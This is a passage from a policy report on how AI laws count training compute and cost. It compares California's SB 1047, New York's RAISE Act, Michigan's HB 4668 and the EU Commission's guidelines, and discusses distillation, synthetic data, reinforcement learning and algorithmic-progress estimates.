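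Casper and colleagues also claim that the figure omits the compute used to train R1, from which V3 learned by distillation. DeepSeek's technical report indirectly supports this claim. It describes distilling an R1 model's reasoning ability into V3 during post-training, but its cost table has no line for R1, and the $10,000 for post-training could hardly include training a teacher model.

The size of the omission is less clear. DeepSeek's released R1 was built on V3's base model, so adding all of R1's development cost to V3's would count the same pre-training twice. Denain and Wu avoid this by counting a base model once when a company also releases a fine-tuned version. If DeepSeek's teacher model was also built on V3's base model, the omission would be R1's additional training, which may be small compared with V3's pre-training. Casper and colleagues conclude that the project looked far cheaper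 than it was. The research that DeepSeek openly excluded is probably stronger evidence for that than R1 is.

### What the state bills counted

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers were to assess that cost using average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would also have been covered if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

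New York followed with the RAISE Act. The version legislators passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), kept the same pair of limits but counted only the final training run. It added a lower limit of $5 million for models distilled from a covered model. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley, the governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amendment in March 2026. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the earlier article and drops the cost test and the distillation clause. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

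Michigan's House Bill 4668, the *Artificial intelligence safety and security transparency act* (Michigan Legislature, 2025), sets its thresholds in dollars rather than operations. It covers developers who have used at least $5 million of computing on one model and at least $100 million on all their models in the past 12 months. An earlier version of New York's bill, published by the New York State Senate, had two similar dollar thresholds. BillTrack50 lists the Michigan bill's last action as a referral to a committee in September 2025.

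| | SB 1047 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended | Michigan HB 4668 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | over 10²⁶ | over 10²⁶ | over 10²⁶ | no count |
| Cost of one model | and over $100 million | and over $100 million | no test | $5 million or more |
| Developer's total cost | no test | over $100 million | no test (revenue instead) | $100 million or more in 12 months |
| Computing included | training | final training run | training and later modifications | computing used to develop the model |
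| Cloud price | average at start of training | average published price at start of training | none | prevailing price at time of use |
| Lower limit | fine-tuning: 3 × 10²⁵ and $10 million | distillation: $5 million | none | none |
| Consumer-price indexing | from 2026 | none | none | none |

All three cost tests use market rent. The advantage is that two companies that run the same chips for the same time get the same cost, even if one bought its chips cheaply or wrote them off years ago. This matters most for Google, whose TPU v6e chips deliver 5.9 times as much peak performance per dollar as an H100 at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, according to Epoch AI. Under a rule based on actual spending, Google could use far more computing than a competitor before reaching the limit.

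However, the definitions don't specify how to average prices. An average could include short rentals or only contracts of a year or more, and old chips or only those the developer used. At $2 per chip-hour, DeepSeek-V3 costs $5.6 million, but at $1.75 it costs $4.9 million and falls below Michigan's and New York's $5 million limits. Denain and Wu treat anything from $1.50 to $3 as plausible for the same type of chip.

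*The FRONTIER Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, instead counts amounts that companies expense, capitalise, deduct or amortise in their accounts or tax returns, including those for security and evaluation as well as training. Auditors already check such accounts, and no one has to agree on an average rent. But companies choose different depreciation schedules, so identical training runs could have different costs. Counting security and evaluation also gives a developer near the limit a reason to spend less on them.

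Michigan's wording raises a different problem, since a developer could take "a quantity of computing power" used to develop a model to mean either the final run or the whole project. At OpenAI's ratio of about one to ten, a project that used $100 million of computing would include a final run of less than $10 million.

New York's distillation clause would have missed most cheap competitors. The duties applied only to a "large developer", defined as one that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models. A newcomer that distilled another company's model for $6 million would have produced a "frontier model" without being a large developer. The clause mainly extended large developers' duties to their smaller models. It also applied only when the distillation method was supervised and the teacher model was larger than the student.

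SB 1047 also regulated "derivatives" of covered models. These included copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under the bill's literal wording, a copy fine-tuned for $5 million and not combined with other software was neither a covered model nor a derivative. This was probably a drafting error, since an outsider would use a cheap modification like this to remove a model's safeguards.

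### Which of the two limits applies

When a law requires both conditions, only the stricter one matters. Denain and Wu's formula converts operations into dollars:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

At the H100's BF16 peak of 989 trillion operations per second, 35% utilisation and a rent of $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations take 80 million chip-hours and cost $160 million. A developer paying those prices would pass the $100 million limit before reaching 10²⁶ operations, so the operation count would determine when the model became covered. Training in FP8 takes 37% less time, according to NVIDIA's timings for Llama 3.1 405B. The same operations would then cost $101 million, and a slightly lower rent would put the model outside the law.

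Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10²⁶ operations would cost $70 million. At that price, a developer could have performed about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations before reaching SB 1047's $100 million threshold, so the dollar limit would already have determined when the bill applied. Legislators presumably added this limit to spare small firms, but anything that made training cheaper also raised the number of operations a developer could perform before the bill applied.

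For fine-tuning, the two limits were much further apart. At $160 million per 10²⁶ operations, 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost $48 million, nearly five times the dollar limit, so coverage would nearly always have depended on the operation count.

### How a dollar limit drifts

This gets worse every year as computing performance gets cheaper. Epoch AI combined sales, prices and peak speeds for 24 types of AI chip and found that the average dollar spent on them bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025 (90% confidence interval 36–66%). At that rate, a fixed sum buys twice as much performance after 1.7 years and about five times as much after four.

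The 49% rate is adjusted for consumer prices. Without that adjustment, it is 45%. At that rate, a limit of $100 million would have to fall to $69 million after one year and about $23 million after four to keep buying the same amount of performance. Indexing a limit to consumer prices, as SB 1047 did from 2026, raises it instead, which makes the drift slightly faster.

At that rate, starting from the BF16 costs above, 10²⁶ operations would cost less than $100 million after about 15 months. SB 1047's dollar limit, rather than its operation count, would then decide whether a model was covered. After four years, a developer could perform 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations without being covered, or 3.1 × 10²⁶ if the limit rose with consumer prices throughout.

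The bill's updating mechanism could not have corrected this. From 2027, a state agency was to set the number of operations, but the dollar amounts remained in the statute, adjusted only for inflation. Once the dollar limit determined which models were covered, lowering the operation count would have had no effect. The agency could still have exempted more models by raising the count, but only the legislature could have restored coverage of models that cost less than the dollar limit.

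The 49% figure should be used cautiously to forecast costs as the state bills count them. Epoch AI measures performance as peak speed multiplied by bit length, as the export controls do, and uses purchase prices. The bills use rents, which also depend on how scarce chips are. The gains also varied by year. Chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, while those bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those bought in 2024, as buyers moved to NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation. A statute that automatically lowered its limit to match a 49% yearly gain would have cut it too much in 2024 and too little in 2025. Epoch AI's older *Trends in GPU price-performance* found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for AI chips and every 2.46 years for a wider range of graphics processors.

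Another price index would not necessarily help. In a separate comparison of leading chips, Epoch AI adjusts for inflation using a producer price index for the data industry instead of consumer prices, and the gain in performance per dollar remains after the adjustment. An index that removed this gain entirely would have to track the price of an operation, and a cost limit set at the current price of 10²⁶ operations would be equivalent to a limit of 10²⁶ operations.

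Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, the most expensive training run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Recent growth may be slower. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's data to July 2026 and reports a roughly tenfold increase since GPT-4, compared with the eighteenfold increase that the earlier trend would give. Unpublished costs could explain part of the difference.

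Spending by whole companies has grown faster still. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That is about $109 million a day, although much of it presumably paid for serving customers. A $100 million limit therefore covers models further and further below the most expensive ones, while the models just under the limit become more powerful.

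### Separate triggers for cost and operations

Casper and colleagues recommend that cost and operations each be enough to trigger a duty. California and New York required both, which makes avoidance easier because a developer has to stay below only one limit instead of two.

The main example is training data. Machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot of computing, while data written by people is expensive and takes none. Suppose a developer has $60 million to spend on data. At $2 per chip-hour and 10% utilisation, which is plausible for generating text, a model with 405 billion parameters could produce 13 trillion tokens. This would add 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to exceed the EU's threshold before the developer began training a new model on the data. Paying experts to write answers instead would add no operations.

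None of the state bills would have captured that difference, because they counted only the cost of computing. They defined cost as chip-hours multiplied by a market price, which adds little to a count of operations beyond the price and efficiency of the hardware. The argument for separate triggers supports including data in the definition of cost. Even Casper and colleagues' definition of development is ambiguous, since it includes data curation but excludes human labour. Under that definition, a vendor's invoice for expert answers would apparently count, but the wages of employees who wrote the same answers might not.

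They also argue that compute and cost can each serve as a check on the other. A developer that buys answers from another company's model cannot know how many operations they took, but it has an invoice. Such purchases are therefore worth recording, though the amounts may be far too small to trigger a duty. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude. At an illustrative two cents each, these would cost about $260,000. The price of using a model reflects what it costs to run and what competitors charge, so it gives a regulator little indication of how much a student model can learn from it.

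A trigger based on cost alone also covers inefficient developers. At 15% utilisation and $3 per chip-hour, $100 million pays for 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations in BF16. At 35% and $1.50, it pays for 8.3 × 10²⁵, nearly five times as many. The first developer would have the same duties as the second despite training a much weaker model, and could lose those duties if rental prices fell.

A separate cost trigger is therefore worth having only if it measures something besides computing. A regulator could ask for spending on data and model outputs in dollars, and for computing in chip-hours and operations. Auditors could check the chip-hours against the machines' records, and nobody would have to decide the average cost of a chip-hour.

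## 2024–2025: rules for which computation belongs to a model

A regulator who counts raw operations still has to decide which ones belong to a given model. The choice made little difference when legislators drafted the EU AI Act, because pre-training then made up 90 to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, an essay written with policy writers at Google DeepMind. Developers have since moved a good deal of computation outside the pre-training run. In 2024 and 2025, an industry association, three independent researchers, the JRC's outside experts and the European Commission each published rules for which of this computation to count, and their totals for the same model can differ by a factor of twelve.

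### Work outside the training run

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. These can be finished text or the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, which carry more information than the one token that actually follows. Producing the student involves three computations: training the teacher, generating the teacher's outputs, and training the student. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute, counting only DistilBERT's own training. More recently, Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

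When the teacher's output is text, distillation is also synthetic data generation, so an accounting rule that treats the two differently will produce different totals for the same work. Generation can take a lot of compute. In the extreme case of phi-4, a Microsoft model trained largely on text from stronger models, Epoch AI estimates that generation took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget. The size of the finished dataset is a poor guide to the compute used to generate it because, as Erben and colleagues point out, a developer might generate ten answers or a hundred for each one it keeps.

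Reinforcement learning mixes generation and training more closely. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program or a second model (a reward model) scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts can take far more computation than training on them. For AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind trained in 2017 purely by having it play against itself, Erben and colleagues put the search for each move at about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and the training on that move at 10¹¹. Counting only the training would have captured less than 0.2% of the computation.

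Language models are less extreme. Generating an attempt takes two operations per active parameter per token, and training on it takes six. If the developer trains on every attempt, generation is a quarter of the total. If it keeps one attempt in 16, generation takes 32 operations for every six of training, or 84% of the total. Generating attempts and training on them have together taken up a rising share of a model's total compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek spent about 20% of R1's compute on post-training, and say they would not have expected this a year earlier.

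Developers also merge models. Averaging several snapshots from one training run is common and adds almost no computation. Other methods average models trained on different data, or join separately trained models as the experts of a mixture-of-experts model. The merged model's parameters are then the product of computation from several training runs.

Denain and Wu found that companies' research spending also covers experiments and unreleased models. The released model contains none of the parameters from these runs, although its designers may have chosen every detail because an alternative had failed.

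### Four sets of rules

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, from 2024, gives the view of an association of large AI developers. It defines a model as all the components that a developer has trained together end to end, at least partly. If a developer joins several models and trains the result further, all their computation counts, but a chat model and a safety filter that only run side by side have separate totals. Discarded branches do not count, nor does recomputation, in which a chip saves memory by calculating intermediate values again instead of storing them. Excluding recomputation can leave out a quarter of the operations performed, because a developer that repeats the whole forward pass performs eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. Approximations may change the total by up to 5% altogether, and a developer needs to report only the best variant of each foundation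 model in a period such as six months. The brief has no rule for distillation or synthetic data.

Casper and colleagues instead start by counting all the computation a developer uses, including multiplications by zero, data curation, teacher models, discarded branches and recomputation. They then subtract openly available resources and work done only to reduce risks to society. Developers could estimate what they cannot measure, but would have to produce an auditable report that lists each activity, the calculation behind its total and the grounds for any exemption. Their main concern is the "distillation loophole", in which a developer trains a low-compute student model on the outputs of a high-compute teacher and reports only the student's compute. They argue that the Forum's rules permit this.

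Erben and colleagues propose three rules. The first covers computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's search meets the rule's second condition, because the positions it found would have been much less useful for training a different network.

Their most detailed example is Tülu 405B, whose developer, AllenAI, published its recipe for a method called direct preference optimisation. Several models answer a set of prompts, another model grades the answers, and Tülu trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer. The prompts, answers and grades could help train any model, so the total excludes the compute used to produce them. Training also needs the probabilities that an earlier version of Tülu assigns to each answer. The compute used to calculate these counts, because they are useless to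 any other model. Calculating them and running the training took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, five orders of magnitude less than the model's total of 4 × 10²⁵.

Such amounts fall under another of the three rules, which lets developers omit minor items that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the authority asks for them. A developer with a true total of 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore report 1.0 × 10²⁵. The remaining rule is to take the geometric mean of the parameter-based and hardware-based estimates. The 20% limit is the typical gap between this mean and either estimate, rounded up.

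In July 2025, the European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. They do not bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. The general rule in their annex is to count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, even for samples the developer rejects. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The rule also covers compute used to train any existing weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from.

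The annex then exempts several things:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and red-teaming that do nothing for the model's capabilities
- research that helps only through lessons people learn from it
- training the teacher in distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as reward models
- recomputation to save memory

Developers can use either estimation method if they believe the true value is within 30% of the figure they report. For a run of exactly 10²⁵ FLOP, acceptable reports range from 7.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵. A company that reports 8 × 10²⁴ may have crossed the 10²⁵ threshold without breaking the accuracy rule.

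| | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | no rule | count | leave out | leave out |
| Generating private synthetic text | no rule | count | leave out if reusable | count, with rejected samples |
| Discarded runs | leave out | count | leave out | leave out if only people learn from them |
| Recomputation | leave out | count | no rule | leave out |
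| Safety training | no rule | leave out if it adds no capability | count | count |
| Tolerance | 5% for approximations | reasonable estimates | minor items up to 20% | 30% error |

### A teacher and a student

A hypothetical example shows which of these differences matter. A company trains a teacher model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The teacher has 100 billion active parameters and generates a trillion tokens of text. At two operations per active parameter per token, this takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The company then trains a student model with 30 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including the teacher's text, which takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the formula 6ND. It keeps the teacher's text private.

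| The student's total, in FLOP | The company's own closed teacher | Another company's open teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Erben and colleagues | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| European Commission | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Casper and colleagues | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |

The student exceeds the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP only if the teacher's training compute is counted. Whether to count the compute used to generate the synthetic text has caused at least as much argument, but counting it changes the total by 11%.

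Suppose instead that the teacher writes no text but supplies its probabilities for all 10 trillion tokens. That takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the student's own training, and including it brings the total to 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Erben and colleagues list this kind of distillation among the things to count, but their own test doesn't clearly support counting it. A finished teacher's probabilities for a fixed text don't depend on the student, so the company could store them and train ten students on them. Erben and colleagues concede in their annex that distillation needs separate consideration.

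Or suppose the company keeps only the best 1% of what the teacher writes. It must then generate 100 trillion tokens to keep one trillion, which takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission counts rejected samples, so the student would pass the threshold because of text it was not trained on.

### Whether a student inherits its teacher's total

If the total is meant to indicate ability, there is a strong case for including the teacher's compute. DistilBERT's performance was much closer to what its teacher's compute would suggest than to what its own would. The Commission apparently once favored counting teachers' compute too, since Casper and colleagues cite its draft guidelines in support. The final guidelines exempt it without giving a reason.

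There are good reasons, however, not to add a teacher's whole total to each student's. Even a model with 100 million parameters, trained on a few thousand of the teacher's answers to sort customer complaints, would have a total above 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The same operations would also be counted many times. If the company made ten students from its teacher, their totals would add up to 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although the chips had performed only 4 × 10²⁵ operations for all eleven models.

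Dividing the teacher's training compute among its uses would avoid double counting, but it would also remove most of the effect of counting that compute toward the student. If the teacher wrote 1,000 trillion tokens over its life, mainly for paying customers, the trillion written for the student would account for a thousandth of the training compute, or 2 × 10²² FLOP. Erben and colleagues doubt that any division could be right, because nobody knows how compute spent on a teacher translates into better data, let alone how to express the student's improvement as a number of operations.

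The loophole is also narrower in the EU than it appears from the table. A teacher trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is itself above the threshold, so its developer has duties once the teacher is on the market. The European Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. That might cover a company that never released its teacher but used it to make a commercial student.

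The guidelines also treat everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and they list distillation among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. A student made by pruning the teacher and briefly retraining it could therefore legally be the same model as the teacher. The student in the hypothetical case is probably a new model, because it has its own 10-trillion-token training run. The guidelines don't specify how to distinguish the two cases.

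The exemption for training a teacher applies even if the teacher "coincides with the concerned model". Read literally, this would let a company train a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, use it to teach a new model with the same design, and report only the second run. A developer's lawyer could argue for this, but the general rule supports the opposite reading, and the Commission would be unlikely to accept the argument.

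A teacher model from another developer is harder to account for. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists using richer companies' models, for example to generate training data, as one of three ways developers with little compute can catch up. In that case, the student's developer has no duties, and the teacher's developer has duties only for the teacher. Casper and colleagues would have the student's developer estimate an amount of compute it cannot know. It would be simpler to require a separate report of which model was the teacher, how many tokens it supplied and in what form. Nobody would have to convert this information into operations, and the Commission could use it to decide whether to examine a student below the threshold.

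### Synthetic data and Recital 111

Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to train or run a model that generates reusable data. They argue that such data stays useful after the training run and can be used for other models, much like human-written text, for which nobody counts any operations. An auditor is also unlikely to be able to tell which parts of a dataset came from a model, or from which one. Finally, they consider it unfair for a company that generates its own data to have a higher total than one that buys the same data.

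The obstacle is Recital 111, which expressly counts synthetic data generation. The authors acknowledge this but don't resolve it. They were advising on how to apply a law, and a regulator could hardly adopt a definition that excludes one of the three activities the law gives as examples.

Their dividing line is also unclear. They count attempts that a model writes during reinforcement learning because those attempts depend on its current state. Attempts written by last week's copy of the model still depend on something close to that state, while attempts written by last year's version are presumably reusable data, and the test sets no cut-off between the two. A developer could therefore lower its total by generating attempts in large batches and training on them later. The European Commission prevents this by counting the generation whether or not the attempts are reusable.

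The Commission's exemption for public data creates a different loophole. The exemption exists because developers who collect text from the internet cannot tell how much of it a model wrote, but it has no exception for data that the developer published itself. The company that keeps 1% of its teacher's text could put the trillion selected tokens online and argue that the 2 × 10²⁵ operations behind them no longer count. It is unclear whether the 99 trillion rejected tokens would still count. Having to give competitors an expensive dataset may be enough to deter the company. It would be safer to add an exception like the one that Casper and colleagues propose for open resources, under which anything the developer itself released within, say, six months before starting on the new model still counts.

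### Discarded runs

Three of the four sets of rules exclude failed experiments. The Frontier Model Forum reasons that the final model does not explicitly include information from discarded branches. Erben and colleagues compare experiments to earlier published research, which also helps later models but is not counted in their totals.

Including them would greatly increase the totals. The hypothetical student model's 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would become about 1.9 × 10²⁵ at OpenAI's 2024 ratio of final runs to all research compute, which was about one to ten. This estimate is rough because it applies a spending ratio to operations, and it attributes to one model basic research that helped many. But it shows that a threshold designed for final runs could not remain at 10²⁵ FLOP if the count included all research compute.

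Casper and colleagues object that excluding discarded branches lets developers hide substantial parts of the work. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether to count a company's basic research, and rely on itemised reports to show how each developer has treated it. Their objection is most convincing when training runs compete with one another. If a company trains ten candidates with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP each and releases the best, the Forum and the JRC's experts would count only 2 × 10²⁴, even though the company needed all ten runs to find the model it released. The European Commission applies the same reasoning when it counts the compute used to generate rejected text samples.

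Its exemption for research doesn't clearly cover the nine losing candidates when a developer trains ten models and keeps the best, because those runs help select the final model as well as teach people something. A standard could reasonably exclude research and still count every full-sized run from which the developer picked the final model. The developer plans those runs as a group, so it knows the total compute in advance, and no one has to divide that total among several products.

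### Small models and modified models

The guidelines use operation counts for two further questions for which the Act set no number. One is whether a model is "general-purpose", which determines whether its developer has even the basic duties, such as documentation and a copyright policy. The European Commission's indicative criterion is that the model was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

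The figure is meant to represent a model that a recital of the Act describes as general, with a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. To support it, the Commission calculated totals for eight models with between 0.6 and 3.8 billion parameters, which ranged from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The model with the most parameters had the lowest total because it was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, while the smallest was trained on 36 trillion and exceeded the figure. So the figure depends on how much data developers currently use to train small models. By the formula 6ND, a billion-parameter model needs almost 17 trillion tokens to reach it.

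The 10²³ FLOP criterion is only a presumption, for models both above and below it. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10²⁴ FLOP, and an exceptionally versatile model is general-purpose even below 10²³. For this criterion, developers count only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, so they need a separate, broader total for the 10²⁵ threshold. The two totals would differ by a factor of several hundred for a model trained like AlphaGo Zero.

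Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties when the modification changes the model significantly. The indicator is training compute greater than a third of the original model's. For Llama 3.1 405B, the limit would be 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A modifier who does not know the original total and cannot estimate it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other. If the original had systemic risk, the modified model has it too.

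The Commission chose a relative limit because training a larger model on the same data takes more operations. California's SB 1047 used a fixed threshold for fine-tuning, so a company could have fine-tuned a small model with many times its original training compute without reaching it.

A third is still a high threshold, and the Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach it. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, used a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. This training raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 10 to 71%. DeepSeek was modifying its own model, but another company could have done the same to that base model and stayed well below a third. The Commission could still have applied the underlying test of a significant change, but the compute indicator would have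 given the wrong result for an obviously significant change.

There is also a gap between the two thresholds. If one company trains a base model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a second company adds 2 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵. Under the indicative criterion, neither would have to notify the Commission, because the first company did not do the extra training and the second used only 22% of the original compute.

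### Open resources and safety work

The main disagreement about open models is whether developers who build on them should count the compute used to train them. Casper and colleagues would leave out openly released resources because how they were made is often poorly documented and because they give everyone the same abilities without effort. The European Commission exempts the compute used to generate public synthetic data but counts the compute used to train existing weights. If a company takes an open model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and adds 4 × 10²⁴, it has used 44% of the original compute and become a provider. The Commission would count a total of 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while Casper and colleagues would count 4 × 10²⁴.

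Which rule is better depends on the purpose of the legal duty. The exemption makes sense if the law is meant to address what a developer has added to the capabilities already in circulation, as the AI Diffusion Rule partly was. The AI Act's presumption is about what the model can do, regardless of who did the training. The Commission's rule is better for that purpose, although the company must find out or estimate a total that the original developer may not have published.

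Casper and colleagues want developers to be able to exempt compute used for activities whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society and which do not make the model more capable. Examples are removing child abuse material from training data, teaching the model to refuse criminal requests, and testing for threats to national security. Without this exemption, they argue, a threshold would discourage such work. They would require an auditable justification because companies may present ordinary improvements as safety measures.

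Erben and colleagues oppose exempting safety training because it often improves capabilities too and is hard to separate from training that does. They add that records of chip use show how many operations a cluster performed but not what each was for, so a developer that wanted to exempt one technique might have to run it on separate machines.

Developers are unlikely to skip safety work to lower their compute totals, except perhaps when a model is almost exactly at the threshold, because the savings are small. Erben and colleagues estimate that the supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B took 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1% of its pre-training compute. If a third of that had taught the model to refuse requests, leaving it out would have lowered the total by 0.3%. Filtering all 15.6 trillion training tokens with a billion-parameter classifier would take 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than 0.1% of pre-training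 compute. Large-scale testing could take more, but the European Commission already exempts it on the simpler ground that it doesn't change the model's capabilities. An auditor can check whether a computation changed the parameters much more easily than they can check why the developer ran it.

### Old rules and new techniques

A rulebook that needs an amendment for each new method will usually lag behind practice. Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025, was developed with a method that none of the four rulebooks mentions. According to Epoch AI, its developers used models to generate entire practice environments, with tools, tasks and grading criteria. Casper and colleagues would count this as work upstream of the model. The European Commission would presumably count it as compute that contributed to capabilities, unless the developer published the environments. The test of Erben and colleagues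 excludes the compute used to build an environment, because any model could practise in it, but counts the model's own attempts there. The Frontier Model Forum's principles do not settle the question. The other three rulebooks each cover the method through a general clause.

Exemptions that name a technique work less well because the technique can come to use more compute. For example, Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's researchers partly credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Training such models can take substantial compute, and the European Commission exempts all of it, however much is used. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to train a second model if the two models improve each other during training. Otherwise, they would count only the compute used to run it.

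Their own rules for merging have the same weakness. They add up the separate runs when models are averaged after training on different data, but count only the largest run when models are joined as experts, arguing that joining them creates few new abilities. Ten models of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would therefore total up to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the developer averaged them, but 9 × 10²⁴ if it joined them as experts. They concede that developers could hide operations this way and suggest changing the rule if that happens. The European Commission adds up the training of all weights that go into a model, however they are combined, so developers can't lower the total by choosing a different method.

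The exemption for lessons learnt by humans may become outdated in a less obvious way. It assumes that people run experiments, read the results and decide what to try next. If an AI system does this and adjusts the training recipe itself, the experiments contribute to the model without a human first learning from them. Under a literal reading of the exemption, the compute used in those experiments would then count. Automating research could therefore raise a developer's total several times over, even if the resulting model were no different.

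A ceiling would make such exemptions safer. The 20% allowance of Erben and colleagues is probably too generous for a model close to a threshold, but it covers all minor items together and stops applying when their total exceeds 20%. If the Commission's exemption for auxiliary models applied only up to a fixed share of total compute, reward models would start to count once they exceeded that share, without anyone having to notice their growth and amend the list.

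## Better algorithms: how much ability one operation buys

Even if everyone counted operations the same way, the same total would produce a better model each year, because developers keep improving their designs, training methods and data. Estimates of the yearly gain range from less than twofold to about sixtyfold, largely because researchers measure different things. The choice of estimate determines how fast a threshold must fall to keep covering the same ability. After three years, a threshold based on a sixfold yearly gain would be one-eighth of one based on a threefold gain.

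### Effective compute

If the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of g each year, a run of C operations that takes place t years after a reference date has

effective compute = C × gᵗ

Effective compute is the number of operations the developer would have needed to train an equally capable model with the methods of the reference date. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year (g = 3), a run of 10²⁵ FLOP two years after that date has an effective compute of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Equivalently, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train at the reference date takes 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP two years later.

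The formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small runs and large ones, which may be false. Its result also depends on how C is counted. DistilBERT nearly matched its teacher with 3% of the compute, a 33-fold gain in efficiency if only the student's training counts. If the teacher's training counts too, the student took slightly more compute than the teacher, so there was no gain. A regulator who wants to adjust a threshold by g therefore needs an estimate from a study that counts operations the same way the law does.

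### Fitting the loss of published models

The estimate that people cite most often comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 whose developers or other researchers had measured the loss on standard collections of text. They started from a known scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before. E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other two terms are the errors due to a finite model and finite data. The study added progress over time by multiplying N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date. The growth rates that best fit the 231 models show how much larger an older model, or its dataset, would have had to be to match a newer one.

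Training compute is roughly 6ND, so the growth rates of effective model size and effective data add. If effective model size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every eight. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and chose one that accurately predicted the loss of models left out of the fit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that this version implies effective compute doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, effective compute grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3, which most writers round to three.

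The interval probably understates the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay by one of the study's authors, gives a range of 1.5 to 64 times a year after a data update. Its writer also accepts Parker Whitfill's criticism that the equation treats all developers at a given date as equally good, when some have better methods and data. If those developers also have the most compute, the fit cannot separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods and data. Whitfill argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

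The study covers only pre-training, and its data end in 2023. It documents the decade before compute thresholds were introduced well, but it is weak evidence about the years since.

### Linking benchmarks

Loss on a fixed text can be measured for old and new models alike, but most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) links 38 benchmarks through models tested on several of them, so that even two models never tested on the same benchmark can be placed on a common scale. It uses 1,324 scores from 179 models to estimate one number for each model's ability and one for each benchmark's difficulty. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as ability increases relative to difficulty.

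The next step relates ability to training compute:

ability = k × ln C + b
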